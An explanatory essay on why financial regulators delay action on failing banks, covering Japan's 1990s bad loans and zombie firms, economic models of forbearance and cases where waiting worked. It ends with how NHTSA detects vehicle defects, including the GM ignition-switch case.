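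Officials had reasons to wait. If banks seized and sold land, its price would fall further and more loans would go bad. Banks also owned large stakes in their customers, so falling share prices weakened them. In summer 1992 the ministry calculated that some banks would be insolvent if the main share index fell below 12,000, and many if it fell below 10,000, even before they admitted any loan losses. On 19 August the index fell to 14,194. Closing banks safely would take tens of trillions of yen of public money, and depositors would learn how bad things were if the ministry asked parliament for it. In 1927 a parliamentary debate on a bank rescue had set off a bank run. So the ministry decided to let banks write off their bad loans gradually out of profits and gains on shares.

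By January 1991 staff at the Bank of Japan had concluded that the authorities should close insolvent banks, protect the depositors and replace the managers. The Ministry of Finance replied that such banks might become solvent again if land and share prices recovered. In August 1992 the prime minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, suggested that he would use public money if necessary. The ministry's top civil servant, business leaders and the bankers' association rejected the idea, and he dropped it.

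Himino, who headed Japan's financial regulator when his book appeared, thinks the ministry had little choice without stronger legal powers and the money to use them. He points to Indonesia, which closed 16 banks on the advice of the International Monetary Fund in 1997 without a proper safety net and suffered a disastrous bank run. He is defending colleagues, but his argument is persuasive about closing banks. It is less persuasive about the published figures, because the ministry needed no new law to count bad loans honestly. The ministry feared that an honest count would cause panic, but depositors did not queue across the country until more than two years after it acknowledged a total of about 40 trillion yen in 1995.

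Caballero and colleagues give examples of official reassurance continuing long after that. In 1997 the ministry was still insisting that banks would need no public money. That November a leading bank and one of the four biggest securities firms collapsed, and queues formed outside bank branches in several cities. By the end of March 1998 the government had put 1.8 trillion yen into 21 banks. In February 1999 Eisuke Sakakibara, the vice minister for international finance, said the problems "would be over within a matter of weeks." The panic did die down in March, after the government put in another 7.5 trillion yen, but the bad loans took years longer to resolve.

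The third denial came in 2002 from the Financial Services Agency, whose predecessor had taken over bank supervision from the ministry in 1998. The agency claimed that the banks had plenty of capital and would need no more public money. Yet the governor of the Bank of Japan had already told parliament that the banks' reported capital ratio of 11 percent in March 2001 would have been 7 percent by American standards. *The Economist* put the big banks' true figure closer to 2 percent, excluding the government's money, expected tax savings and paper gains on property. In 2003 the government had to put capital into another large bank, Resona.

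Some of the capital that banks did raise came from selling shares to life insurers that relied on the banks for their own funding, so both sides looked stronger while little new money came in. When the government nationalised the Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan in October 1998, it saw how inaccurate a bank's books could be. The bank, once among the world's twenty largest, turned out to owe 2.7 trillion yen more than it owned, a shortfall equal to 11 percent of its assets.

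### Which banks propped up which firms

Japanese databases record how much each listed company owes to each lender, so economists could look for evergreening directly. In *Unnatural Selection*, Peek and Rosengren (2003) used these records for companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 1993 to 1999 to estimate what made a bank more likely to increase its loan to a company. They had almost 97,000 observations, each pairing a company with one of its banks in a given year.

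Banks were more likely to increase their loans to companies with lower profits and less cash, especially if the banks were close to their required capital ratio. By Peek and Rosengren's estimates, a bank within one percentage point of the minimum had less than 10 percent higher odds of increasing its loan to an average company than a bank with more than two points to spare. For a company that was losing 5 percent of its assets a year and had little cash, the odds were about 40 percent higher. The statistical evidence that banks near the minimum favored weak companies more strongly is less firm than the evidence that banks in general favored them.

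A bank's lending did not depend on its share price, which is a better guide to its real health than its own accounts. This suggests that banks were protecting their reported capital ratio. The published version of the study, Peek and Rosengren (2005), reaches the same conclusion about banks near the required minimum.

Lenders' relationships with companies also affected who got loans. A Japanese company usually has a main bank, which lends it the most, monitors it and is expected to help in a crisis. Many companies also belong to a *keiretsu*, a group of firms that own shares in one another. Main banks favoured weak companies more than any other kind of lender did. Insurers and other non-bank lenders outside the company's group showed no clear tendency to favour weak borrowers. They had no ties of loyalty to the company, and the government put less pressure on them to keep it alive. Government-controlled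 banks did favour weak companies, so a wish to hide losses cannot be the whole explanation.

There was little sign that the extra credit was rescuing good businesses. Between 1996 and 1998, the share prices of companies whose main banks had increased their loans did about 3 percentage points worse over the following year than those of other companies.

However, struggling companies may ask for more credit because they have a bigger gap to fill between income and bills, and banks may lend it to them without hiding anything. Peek himself later tested this objection in *Lending to Unhealthy Firms in Japan during the Lost Decade* (Peek and Chakraborty, 2016), which found that banks had favoured financially distressed companies to a similar extent during the 1980s boom, when they had far less to hide. Some of the lending that looked like evergreening in the 1990s was probably an ordinary response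 to demand.

Peek and Chakraborty separated companies that were short of money, which may be well worth a loan, from inefficient companies, which produced little from their workers and equipment. Healthy main banks, and banks that supplied only a small part of a company's borrowing, tended to lend more to efficient companies. Troubled main banks tended to lend more to inefficient ones, and the weak companies they supported later did worse. Evergreening was therefore real, but it was concentrated among weak main banks, and the earlier measures probably exaggerated how common it was.

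### Zombie firms and their competitors

A zombie firm is one that would fail without subsidised credit from its lenders. Caballero and colleagues identified zombies by looking for companies that paid implausibly little interest. They could not use low profits because they were studying how zombies affect the rest of the economy, and an industry full of unprofitable firms performs badly by definition.

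The study first calculated the least interest that a company could expect to pay. It applied the previous year's average rate for the safest borrowers to the company's short-term bank loans, and a five-year average of the equivalent long-term rates to its long-term loans. For bonds, it used the lowest interest rate on any convertible bond issued in the past five years. Suppose a company has 10 billion yen of short-term loans at a minimum rate of 2 percent, 20 billion of long-term loans at 3 percent and 10 billion of bonds at 0.5 percent. Its minimum interest bill is 850 million yen. If it pays only 600 million, somebody is subsidising it, and the study counts it as a zombie for that year.

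Between 5 and 15 percent of listed companies were zombies each year until 1993. After 1994 the share stayed above 25 percent, and it reached about 30 percent in the early 2000s. Zombies tended to be smaller than other listed firms, so they held only about 15 percent of all assets. Their share of assets rose from an average of about 3 percent to nearly 10 percent in manufacturing, and from about 4 percent to 20 percent in construction. Manufacturers faced foreign competition, so banks would have had to spend far more to protect them, while construction firms were hurt directly by the fall in land prices.

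The method can mistake a strong company that borrows at unusually low rates for a zombie. It also misses evergreening like that in the example above, where the developer pays a normal interest rate with borrowed money. When the economists counted only companies that met the test three years running, the zombies' estimated share of assets in 2002 was under 9 percent instead of 15 percent. Under their broadest alternative, it was 28 percent. The trend is more reliable than the level because the different versions of the measure rose and fell together.

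Zombie firms hurt healthy competitors by keeping workers those competitors could have hired, which held wages up, and by continuing to sell, which held prices down. Healthy firms therefore had less to gain from expanding, and new firms had less reason to start. In industries with more zombies, companies created fewer jobs and productivity was lower. Other studies that Caballero and colleagues cite found that in many Japanese industries, the firms that closed had been more productive than those that survived.

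They estimated that healthy firms in the 1990s invested between 4 and 36 percent less a year, depending on the industry, than they would have if the share of zombies had stayed at its historical average. This is an extrapolation from statistical relationships, and the upper end deserves some caution. A collapse in demand for new buildings, for example, would both create zombies and discourage healthy builders from investing, even if neither group affected the other.

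### Checking the loans behind the ratio

A bank's capital ratio is accurate only if the bank grades its loans accurately. Japanese banks graded their own borrowers, and they had the most to lose from a harsh grade. The officials who could have overruled them had told the public that the banks were sound, so they also had something to lose. The 8 percent minimum capital ratio may have made this worse, since banks close to the minimum had the strongest reason to hide losses.

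After the panic of 1997, supervisors had widened the definition of a bad loan, which raised the major banks' total for March 1998 from 16 to 22 trillion yen. They had also required banks to set aside more money against doubtful loans. But banks still graded their own loans. A study by the newspaper *Nikkei* found that almost 75 percent of loans to companies that went bankrupt in 2000 had been in the two best categories, sound or in need of monitoring.

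In October 2001 the Financial Services Agency's *Advanced Reform Program* (2001) began to address the grades directly. Inspectors would examine the major banks every year instead of every two years, and would carry out special inspections while the banks were preparing their accounts. The special inspections would concentrate on large borrowers whose reputation in the markets was changing sharply, because the markets' view of a borrower was evidence that no bank controlled. According to Peek and Rosengren, one round of inspections reclassified 34 of 149 companies as in danger of bankruptcy.

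The government's attitude changed more decisively a year later, in September 2002, when Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi replaced the minister in charge of the agency with Heizo Takenaka, an economist who wanted a faster clean-up. The official total of bad loans was then about 52 trillion yen, and some analysts thought the real figure was more than three times as high, as Dawn reported in *Koizumi vows to get rid of bad loans* (2002). A month later, the agency's *Program for Financial Revival* (2002) gave the major banks until March 2005 to halve bad loans as a share of all their loans.

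Several of its measures limited the banks' discretion in assessing their own loans. Major banks lending to the same large borrower had to grade it in line with the banks that assessed their loans properly, so one bank could not rate a company as healthy after stricter lenders had downgraded it. Banks had to base their reserves for large troubled borrowers on the payments they could realistically expect. The agency would publish the total gap between the banks' own assessments and its inspectors' findings, and it threatened formal orders against any bank that, without good reason, failed to narrow its gap.

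The agency also promised to look harder at what banks counted as capital. A bank that makes a loss can usually subtract it from later profits and pay less tax. Japanese banks counted these expected savings as capital, although a bank that never made a profit again would save nothing. The agency asked outside auditors to test the banks' profit forecasts and said it would consider limiting how much of the savings could count. It also said it would check whether banks were raising capital by selling shares to their own borrowers, who may pay for the shares with money the bank lent them.

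The agency still wanted the banks to keep lending to small firms. Under the same programme, it threatened orders against banks that missed their targets for this lending and set up a hotline for firms whose banks had unfairly withdrawn credit. A bank might therefore get into trouble both for being lenient with a large failing company and for refusing credit to a small one.

Bad loans fell from about 8 percent of the major banks' lending in March 2002 to about 5 percent two years later, and the banks met the target by March 2005. The economy was growing again by then, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from inspections.

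In a 2004 article, Hoshi and Kashyap estimated that the episode would cost Japanese taxpayers at least 20 percent of a year's national output. The American thrift crisis cost taxpayers about 2 percent. The Japanese figure was a forecast, since the clean-up was still going on, and it includes losses from the collapse in land prices that would have happened under any policy. Ending the leniency also hurt the economy. Frightened banks cut lending sharply after the failures of November 1997, and Himino cites an estimate that this reduced economic growth by 1.6 percentage points. Company bankruptcies rose from 15,000 in 1996 to 19,000 in 1998.

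### Leniency with a plan attached

After the global financial crisis, Japan tried forbearance again, this time openly. A law of November 2009 required banks to make their best effort to ease repayments for small and medium-sized firms that asked. The Financial Services Agency let banks leave the eased loans out of their published bad-loan figures if the firm had a plan to make the loan sound again, normally within five years, or was likely to produce one within a year. The plans usually involved cutting costs, selling assets and finding new customers. The law set no penalty for refusing, but the minister in charge, Shizuka Kamei, publicly threatened banks that turned small firms away.

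Michalski-Roland, Saito and Schnattinger (2026), in *Forbearance Lending as a Crisis Management Tool*, compared firms more and less exposed to the law, before and after it took effect. They estimate that the law cut the interest rates firms paid by about 40 percent on average between 2010 and 2018, which would lower a 2 percent rate to 1.2 percent. They found no increase in zombie firms, and the more exposed firms performed better.

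The law's effect on the whole economy depends on what would otherwise have happened to the machines and buildings of the firms it kept open. If these had stood idle, output without the law would have been 2.3 percent lower on average. If other firms had taken them over at once, output without the law would have been 1.9 percent higher. Michalski-Roland and colleagues think the first case is closer to the truth, because firms buy less used equipment in recessions. Real economies fall somewhere between the two, but the study does not establish exactly where.

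An earlier version, Roland, Saito and Schnattinger's *Forbearance lending as a crisis management tool* (2024), estimated a smaller cut in interest rates, 18.5 percent, but almost the same gain in output, 2.5 percent. The interest rate figure changed a lot between versions while the output figure barely changed, which suggests that the output estimate depends heavily on the economic model behind it. The same three economists wrote both versions, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier one.

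The law also differed from 1990s practice in several other ways. It covered all banks, so the weakest banks were not the only ones granting relief. It excluded companies that owned banks or belonged to them, and the leniency was public. The plans may have helped, and another study found that about 60 percent of the firms that received easier terms eventually recovered. But every bank that wanted the accounting benefit needed a plan, so there was no comparable group of firms that got relief without one. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the plans from that of cheaper credit or the general recovery after 2009.

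The plans do not seem to have screened out many hopeless cases. Banks accepted about 91 percent of requests while the law was in force. The law expired in March 2013, but the agency kept the rule that let banks report these loans as normal. Over the next six years, banks accepted 97 percent of requests.

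## Why regulators wait, and when waiting pays

American thrift regulators and Japanese finance officials, working under different laws, both left insolvent lenders open for years. Some lacked the money to close them, and some expected prices to recover. But even an official who has the money to close a lender and a realistic forecast may benefit personally from waiting.

### The official's sums and the public's

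Suppose an official learns that a bank is probably insolvent. If she closes it this year, she faces the complaints and lawsuits at once. If she leaves it open, it may recover. If it fails instead, that will probably happen in a few years, when she may have another job. She gains by waiting if:

(chance of failure) × (chance of still being in post) × (blame) < cost of acting now

Suppose a regulator would personally suffer 10 points of trouble for acting now, and 30 points of blame if the bank failed while she was still in the job. If the bank has a 70 percent chance of failing and she has a 40 percent chance of still being in the job when it does, the blame she can expect from waiting is 0.7 × 0.4 × 30, or 8.4 points. That is less than 10, so she waits.

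It makes no difference to the public who is in office. Suppose closing the bank now would cost the insurer $20 million and a later failure would cost $40 million, roughly the doubling that DeGennaro and Thomson found for thrifts. Leaving interest aside, the public gains by waiting if:

(chance of failure) × (cost of a later failure) < cost of closing now

Here the expected cost of waiting is 0.7 × 40, or $28 million, so the public should want the bank closed. With these numbers, the public is better off closing any bank whose chance of failure is above 50 percent, but the official will close it only above 83 percent. Between those two figures, she has reason to wait even though the public would be better off if she closed the bank.

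If the regulator were held responsible for the failure wherever she worked, the middle term would drop out of her formula. She would then act earlier, closing any bank with more than a 33 percent chance of failing, including some that deserved more time.

The formula is crude because it assumes that officials consider only the consequences for themselves, though many consider more than that. It also treats acting as equally hard at any time, when delay probably makes it harder. An official who closes a bank in the third year has to explain why she left it open in the first. A new official has less to explain, which may be why the thrift rescue came under a new president and Japan's tougher programme under a new minister.

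### Careers, reputations and empty threats

The economist Edward Kane's work on the thrift crisis centred on the conflict between officials and taxpayers. Demirgüç-Kunt built on it in *Principal-Agent Problems in Commercial-Bank Failure Decisions* (1991), which modelled two extreme kinds of official. A faithful official compares the insurer's cost of closing a bank today with its cost of waiting another year. Suppose the bank's shortfall is $20 million and the paperwork of closing it costs $2 million, for a total of $22 million. After a year, the expected shortfall is $25 million. The insurer would also spend $1 million on monitoring and perhaps another $1 million on paperwork, since it may have to close the bank then. At 5 percent interest, that $27 million is worth $25.7 million today, more than the $22 million cost of closing now, so the faithful official closes the bank.

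An official with a conflict of interest counts damage to her own career as part of the cost of closing a bank. If she would give up $5 million of the insurer's money to avoid that damage, she puts the total cost of closing at $27 million, and she waits. She earns less than she could in the private sector. In Kane's account, prestige and the prospect of a better-paid job later, often in the industry she regulates, make up the difference. She therefore has reason to care what banks and their trade associations think of her.

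The expected shortfall can grow even if the owners take no new risks. Suppose a bank's assets equal its debts, and over the next year it is equally likely to gain or lose $10 million. On average the bank is no worse off, but the insurer expects to lose $5 million, because it pays for the loss and the owners keep the gain. In Demirgüç-Kunt's model this effect is strongest for banks on the edge of insolvency, which are also the banks officials can most easily persuade themselves to spare.

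In Boot and Thakor's 1993 model, a supervisor keeps a bank open to protect her reputation, at the taxpayer's expense, even without the prospect of an industry job. The public can't directly see how good she is, so it judges her by results, and a closure suggests that she missed something earlier. Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022) list this motive among several others, including fear of setting off a panic and pressure from elected politicians who expect voters to punish them for bank failures. Concealment can also benefit the public, because depositors who see one bank close may doubt every other bank that the same supervisor approved and take their money out of sound ones.

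In Mailath and Mester's 1994 model, regulators also forbear because their threats aren't credible. Suppose a regulator warns that it will close any bank that makes a certain kind of risky loan, and a bank makes one anyway. Closing the bank would now cost $20 million, while leaving it open would cost $15 million on average. The regulator leaves it open, which is the right decision at that point. But bankers expect this, so the warning doesn't deter them. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the best policy to announce is not the best one to carry out. *Towards Time-Consistency in Bank Regulation* (Kahn and Santos, 2015) applies the same logic to crises. Regulators who cannot commit in advance inject capital to avoid the social cost of closures, so banks borrow too much beforehand.

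In these models, even an honest official would forbear. Better pay or a ban on taking jobs in the industry might solve the problem Kane described, but neither would make a threat credible if it is too expensive to carry out.

Regulators also have more reason to rescue banks when many fail at once. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's *Too Many to Fail* (2007), healthy banks can buy a few failed ones, but their capacity to buy shrinks as more banks fail. With ten equal banks, each able to buy one other, the survivors can buy all the failed banks if three fail. If seven fail, the survivors can buy only three, and the other four would go to outside investors who would run them less well, so the regulator does better to rescue some of those four. Bankers who foresee this would rather fail together than alone, so they have reason to lend to the same kinds of borrower.

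### What regulators did when they had the choice

Emerging markets in the 1990s offer a test because so many of their banks got into trouble. *Too Many to Fail?* (Brown and Dinç, 2011) followed the ten largest banks in each of 21 countries from 1994 to 2000. Governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks, and other institutions bought 32. Once a bank has been bought, no one can know whether it would have failed, so the study jointly estimated the chances of state takeover and purchase by another bank.

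Governments were less likely to take over a weak bank when the country's other banks were weak too. For banks in the same condition, the takeover rate was 15 to 40 percent higher in a country whose other banks ranked at the 75th percentile for health than in one whose other banks ranked at the 25th. The effect was stronger for larger banks and in countries with bigger budget deficits. Governments were also less likely to take over banks in the second half of the electoral cycle.

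Brown and Dinç also tested whether governments held back for fear that one failure would spread. If so, banks that had borrowed heavily from other banks should have received more protection, but Brown and Dinç found no clear sign that they did. It also made no difference whether a bank had a published credit rating, which would have made its closure less of a shock to depositors. These measures are rough, because they come from annual accounts and loans between banks often last only a night. Still, together with the results on deficits and elections, the findings suggest that governments waited because of money and politics. The study covered only takeovers and closures, so some governments that seemed to be waiting may have been helping or restricting banks in less visible ways.

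American rules created something closer to an experiment. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal regulators have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, with an examination every 12 or 18 months. The schedule decides whose turn it is, so a bank cannot choose the gentler examiner, and neither examiner systematically arrives when the bank is in worse shape. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5.

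Federal examiners made 62 percent of all downgrades and 69 percent of downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners made more than half of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap between federal and state ratings was widest for a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans and higher capital during the federal turns. Some cleaned up their accounts before a federal visit, so the true gap in toughness is probably larger than measured.

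A bank whose state ratings had been much more lenient than its federal ones (by one standard deviation) was 40 percent more likely to end up in severe distress. This is a correlation, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that state leniency may be associated with other differences they could not measure.

They also found that local unemployment explained more of the state regulators' leniency than any other factor they tested. State agencies with less money and fewer skilled staff were more lenient too. They found no support for the idea that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of industry jobs. This counts against the version of Kane's argument that rests on future employment, but local politics could still explain much of the leniency. A state examiner who spares a bank when jobs are scarce may be trying to help the town rather than herself, but she is still shifting the risk to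 a federal insurance fund.

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses the same rotation to estimate the effects of stricter supervision. Some banks happened to draw a tougher examiner early in the 2008 financial crisis. Supervisors were soon too stretched to look closely at banks they had not already marked as troubled, so these initial differences in strictness persisted. Banks under stricter supervision admitted more losses and paid out less to shareholders. Their chance of failing during the crisis rose by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average failure rate of 3.4 percent. Those that failed closed about a year sooner and cost the insurance fund about 9 percent less relative to their assets. The average failure cost the fund about 23 percent of the bank's assets.

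Some of that saving arose because stricter examiners closed banks that were less troubled to begin with, so it overstates the effect of a year's delay on a given bank. Banks under stricter examiners also lent less in every category, including business loans that defaulted relatively rarely, and they cut staff and branches. Agarwal and colleagues had found no effect on loan growth from ordinary changes of examiner. But strictness apparently does reduce credit in a crisis, when capital is short, so Correia and colleagues accept that temporary forbearance can sometimes be the best policy.

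They also found that supervisors predicted most failures with high accuracy at short range, so ignorance rarely explains delay in the last year or so before a bank fails.

Kang, Lowery and Wardlaw (2015), in *The Costs of Closing Failed Banks*, estimated the costs that regulators attached to closing a bank from their decisions to close banks or keep them open. If closing a bank would have saved the insurer $10 million on average and the regulator kept it open, the regulator must have put the other costs of closure at $10 million or more. Using a model fitted to many such choices, the paper attributes delay to a wish to put off costs, to political influence, and to a reluctance to close the largest and the smallest troubled banks. Fear of a wider panic could explain the reluctance to close the largest banks, but probably not the smallest. The estimate includes both costs to society, such as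 a town losing its bank, and personal costs to the regulator, such as an angry call from a congressman, and it cannot separate them.

### Cases where waiting worked

Waiting can make sense because a closure is hard to undo. If a regulator keeps a bank open for another year, it can still close the bank later, and by then it may have more information. *Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions* traces this argument to Demirgüç-Kunt and to a 1997 model by Fries, Mella-Barral and Perraudin. In the 1980s American regulators chose to wait in two large cases that turned out better than the thrifts did.

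One case of forbearance involved mutual savings banks, which were concentrated in the north-east and had no shareholders. Like the thrifts, they had lent at fixed rates, and rising interest rates hit them just as hard. The FDIC, which insured most of the large ones, arranged mergers for the weakest. From 1982 it supported 29 others, with about $40 billion of assets in total, through net worth certificates, the same exchange of paper that FSLIC used for thrifts. Most of the 29 needed no further help and cancelled the certificates when lower rates restored their profits.

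This is the closest we have to a controlled comparison with the thrifts, since both faced the same shock in the same years and regulators used the same tool. But the FDIC limited the banks' growth while they held the certificates, and it could afford to deal with any that kept losing money. Savings banks also had no shareholders to profit from gambling for resurrection. The comparison makes the programme look slightly better than it was, because the FDIC had already arranged mergers for some of the worst cases.

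Regulators made the other, larger bet after August 1982, when Mexico announced that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt and other countries followed. By the FDIC's figures, eight of the largest American banks had lent about $37 billion to Mexico, Brazil, Venezuela and Argentina, equal to 147 percent of their capital and reserves. Writing those loans down by about two-thirds would have wiped out the banks' capital and reserves. The regulators let them carry most of the debt at close to full value for years. Meanwhile, the banks lent the debtor countries more money, much of which came back as interest, as happened in Japan a decade later.

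The loans never recovered. In May 1987 Citicorp added about $3 billion to its reserves against them, and other banks followed. Under a plan named after Treasury Secretary Nicholas Brady, lenders forgave about a third of the debt between 1989 and 1994. By then the banks could absorb the loss, because regulators had imposed a minimum capital ratio in 1983 on the largest banks, which had previously been exempt, and those banks had earned years of profits from other business. According to the FDIC's *The Banking Crises of the 1980s and Early 1990s* (1998), equity rose as a share of assets over the period, especially at large banks. No big American bank failed because of its loans to developing countries.

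So the regulators misjudged the loans but were right about the banks. Closing or nationalising several of the country's largest banks at once would have been extremely disruptive, and few buyers would have been left. But the insurer's accounts leave out the harm to others. Latin American countries spent much of the decade sending interest abroad while their economies stagnated. In the United States, the FDIC notes, large banks took more risk to raise their profits and moved money into commercial property and company buyouts. Some of the property lending led to large losses around 1990.

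*Zombie Lending and Policy Traps* (Acharya, Lenzu and Wang, 2021) models how much forbearance helps an economy after a shock. Forbearance in the model takes the form of public guarantees that make bank funding cheaper. After a small shock, the central bank can revive lending by cutting interest rates, and no forbearance is needed. After a larger one, rates may already be as low as they can go, and some forbearance then helps by persuading sound banks to lend instead of holding safe assets. Too much of it draws weak banks into lending to unproductive firms, because a guarantee is worth most to a bank with little capital and risky loans.

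Those firms then drag down the productivity of healthy ones, as Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap argued for Japan. If the drag is strong, the best policy is to be more lenient for larger shocks up to a point, and less lenient beyond it, even if that causes a sharp recession. Policymakers who care only about the next few years stay lenient instead, which keeps zombie firms alive and productivity low. Their successors inherit a slump that seems to justify more leniency, and the economy can stay stuck long after the original shock has passed. A short horizon has the same effect here as a low chance of still being in post has in the official's formula.

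In the model, a large injection of capital into the banks can end the trap, but a small one gives only temporary relief. Raising capital requirements late may make things worse, because a bank that has to meet a higher ratio has more reason to keep a bad loan alive if admitting it is expensive. Acharya and colleagues therefore advise raising requirements in good times. The model fits the broad pattern in Japan and southern Europe, but officials can't use it to work out how big the shock is in the first months of a crisis, and the advice for a large shock is the opposite of the advice for a small one.

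### What has to be true for waiting to pay

Rearranging the public's formula shows how much a loss can grow before waiting stops being worthwhile. If a bank that recovers costs the public nothing, waiting breaks even when the chance of failure times the later loss equals the loss today.

| Chance that the bank recovers | Growth in the loss at which waiting breaks even |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
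| 75% | 300% |

About 29 percent of the insolvent thrifts that the GAO followed had recovered by 1986. At that rate, waiting saved money only if losses at the rest grew by less than about 41 percent. That was unlikely among thrifts that were free to double in size every year. By contrast, the farm and energy banks that got waivers in the 1980s still had some capital when the waivers began, and most survived.

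Waiting is therefore justified only when there is reason, beyond the bank's own hopes, to expect recovery. The savings banks' losses came from interest rates, which could fall again. The big banks could outgrow loans that would never be repaid because the rest of their business was steadily profitable. A thrift that had lent to developers on inflated appraisals had neither route to recovery, and it was still making the kind of loans that had caused its losses.

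The loss also has to stay contained, which is the part a regulator can control. Limits on growth and dividends reduce the public's potential loss, whatever the bank's chance of recovery. They also take away much of the owners' chance to gamble and give a bank that could raise new capital a reason to do so.

Immediate action may also cause losses beyond what the insurer pays. Closing eight of the largest banks in one year, or many smaller ones in a region with no healthy buyers, destroys businesses that might have survived a slower process. This argument applies only when banks fail at the same time, so it doesn't justify sparing a single small bank in an otherwise healthy system, though Kang and colleagues found regulators reluctant to close those too.

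A regulator also has to be able to stop waiting. That requires an accurate measure of the loss, which the thrift regulators gave up when they rewrote the accounting rules, and enough money to act, which FSLIC never had. *Should Bank Supervisors in Developing Countries Exercise More or Less Forbearance?* argues that occasional forbearance can be worthwhile under sophisticated regulation, but that supervisors in developing countries should have less freedom to grant it, because information there is poor and officials' interests diverge further from the public's. Banks in those countries also depend less on one another, so a closure does less damage.

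The debt crisis adds another test for waiting, which is whether the calculation includes the losses of everyone harmed by the delay. A bank insurer has no reason to apply this test. The insurer saved money partly because debtor countries kept paying, and in Japan healthy companies lost money when subsidised rivals stayed in business. If these losses count, the loss from waiting grows faster than the insurer's books show, and recovery must be more likely to justify waiting.

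That chance of recovery is also the hardest number to estimate. A regulator can impose a growth limit and a deadline on the first day, but its forecast is a judgement, usually based on the bank's figures, and the official who makes it may have her own reasons for wanting it to be high.

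## Delayed car recalls: when is a defect proven?

A bank examiner can put a dollar figure on a suspected shortfall, but a car regulator first has to decide whether a crash came from a defect or from careless driving, bad weather or ordinary wear. The answer matters in the United States because a manufacturer has to fix a safety-related defect at its own expense.

No American agency approves a new car before it goes on sale. The maker certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can check afterwards. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of its Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas, after telling NHTSA that they met every applicable standard. The agency opened an audit the same day to find out how far Tesla had relied on its own judgement that some standards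 did not apply (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

The standards deal mainly with equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts. For most other faults, including those in driving software, NHTSA relies on the law on defects. A maker that determines that its cars have a safety-related defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, notify the owners and repair the cars free of charge. The five days begin when the maker itself decides there is a defect, so a company can gain time by continuing to study the problem. NHTSA's position is that a company cannot escape the duty by never deciding, and in May 2014 General Motors (GM) agreed to pay $35 million, then the largest civil penalty available, for reporting a defective ignition switch late. But to prove that a report was late, the agency has to establish what the company knew and when, usually years afterwards.

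### From complaint to recall

NHTSA also looks for defects itself, using complaints from drivers and reports from manufacturers. A law passed in 2000 requires manufacturers to send it every claim of death or injury, along with quarterly counts of warranty claims, customer complaints and property damage. The best account of how NHTSA handled this information is *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. It describes the agency's Office of Defects Investigation as it was in 2014 and early 2015, so some of the detail is out of date.

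One employee read every complaint first. In 2014 nearly 78,000 arrived, or about 330 each working day. He spent roughly half his time on other work, which left about 44 seconds per complaint in an eight-hour day. He passed about 10 percent to eight screeners who were more specialised and set the rest aside. The complaints were often hard to use because, he estimated, drivers named the wrong part of the car in 50 to 75 percent of them.

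A screener who saw a pattern could propose an investigation. The heads of the investigating divisions then opened a case, declined the proposal or sent it to a panel. The panel was supposed to meet monthly but met five times in the nine months the auditors reviewed. In 2013 the office received about 50,000 complaints, and its screeners proposed 56 investigations of cars and light trucks. The office did not pursue 32 of the 56 and had no written reason for 18 of those.

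NHTSA begins an investigation with a preliminary evaluation, in which it asks the maker for its records. If it still suspects a defect, it moves to an engineering analysis, with more technical testing and comparisons with other makers' cars. The electric-car news site Electrek reports that NHTSA typically finishes this stage within 18 months and then either closes the case or presses for a recall. If the maker refuses, the agency can announce an initial decision, hold a public meeting and order the recall. The maker can still fight the order in court, where the government must prove the defect anew. Both sides usually prefer to settle, so makers file nearly all recalls themselves, sometimes under pressure from NHTSA.

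### What the agency has to prove

In a 1975 case about wheels on GM trucks, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle is defective if a significant (more than trivial) number of parts fail in ordinary use. The government does not have to explain why they fail. The maker can defend itself by showing that owners abused the vehicle in ways the maker could not have foreseen. A recall also requires that the defect pose an unreasonable risk to safety, which depends on how likely the failure is and how severe its consequences could be.

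NHTSA's lawyers told the Inspector General that the agency must always show that a failure is severe, and must also show either that it is frequent or what causes it. But the official in charge of the screeners wanted all three before he would put a case forward. The director of the defects office thought the cause was unnecessary, and two investigating chiefs thought a pattern of failures mattered more than the cause. Screeners therefore had to guess, and one told the auditors that he used his "gut feeling" to judge the office's interest in a subject. Three were reluctant to propose anything similar to an earlier rejected case.

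The office turned down some strong proposals for investigations. In June 2014 a screener proposed investigating cars that suddenly lost their power steering. The proposal showed a raised risk of crashing and identified the faulty component, and complaints had passed 1,000 by November. The director declined it because he considered the hazard minimal. The office also turned down a proposal to investigate failing headlamps, which had drawn about 400 complaints, partly because officials doubted an investigation would lead to a recall.

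About 70 percent of the investigations opened in 2011 and 2012 led to recalls, and officials liked to keep the figure high. One division chief feared that too many investigations without a recall would damage the office's credibility with manufacturers. But an office with that success rate has probably left many real defects alone. It would seldom investigate a suspected fault with a 30 percent chance of being real, although an investigation takes some staff time and missing the fault may kill people. Bank supervisors face the same lopsided incentive, but here it affected the decision whether to investigate.

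### The General Motors ignition switch

The ignition switch in the GM case turned too easily. A knee against the keys or a heavy key ring could move it from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. This shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes, and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million in the United States. By June 2015 its compensation fund had accepted 114 claims for deaths and 229 for injuries.

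NHTSA had evidence more than ten years earlier. In September 2003 the driver of a Saturn Ion complained that the engine had shut off three times when a knee touched the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour on a freeway. Contractors working for the defects office filed the complaint under headlight switches and "unknown or other". In March 2005 GM forwarded a report from one of its employees, whose Chevrolet Cobalt had stalled on a highway in the same way. GM filed it under engine cooling. Carmakers had only 24 categories to choose from for cars with more than 15,000 components, and none was for ignition switches. That June a Cobalt owner sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM, in which she wrote, "This is a safety/recall issue if there ever was one."

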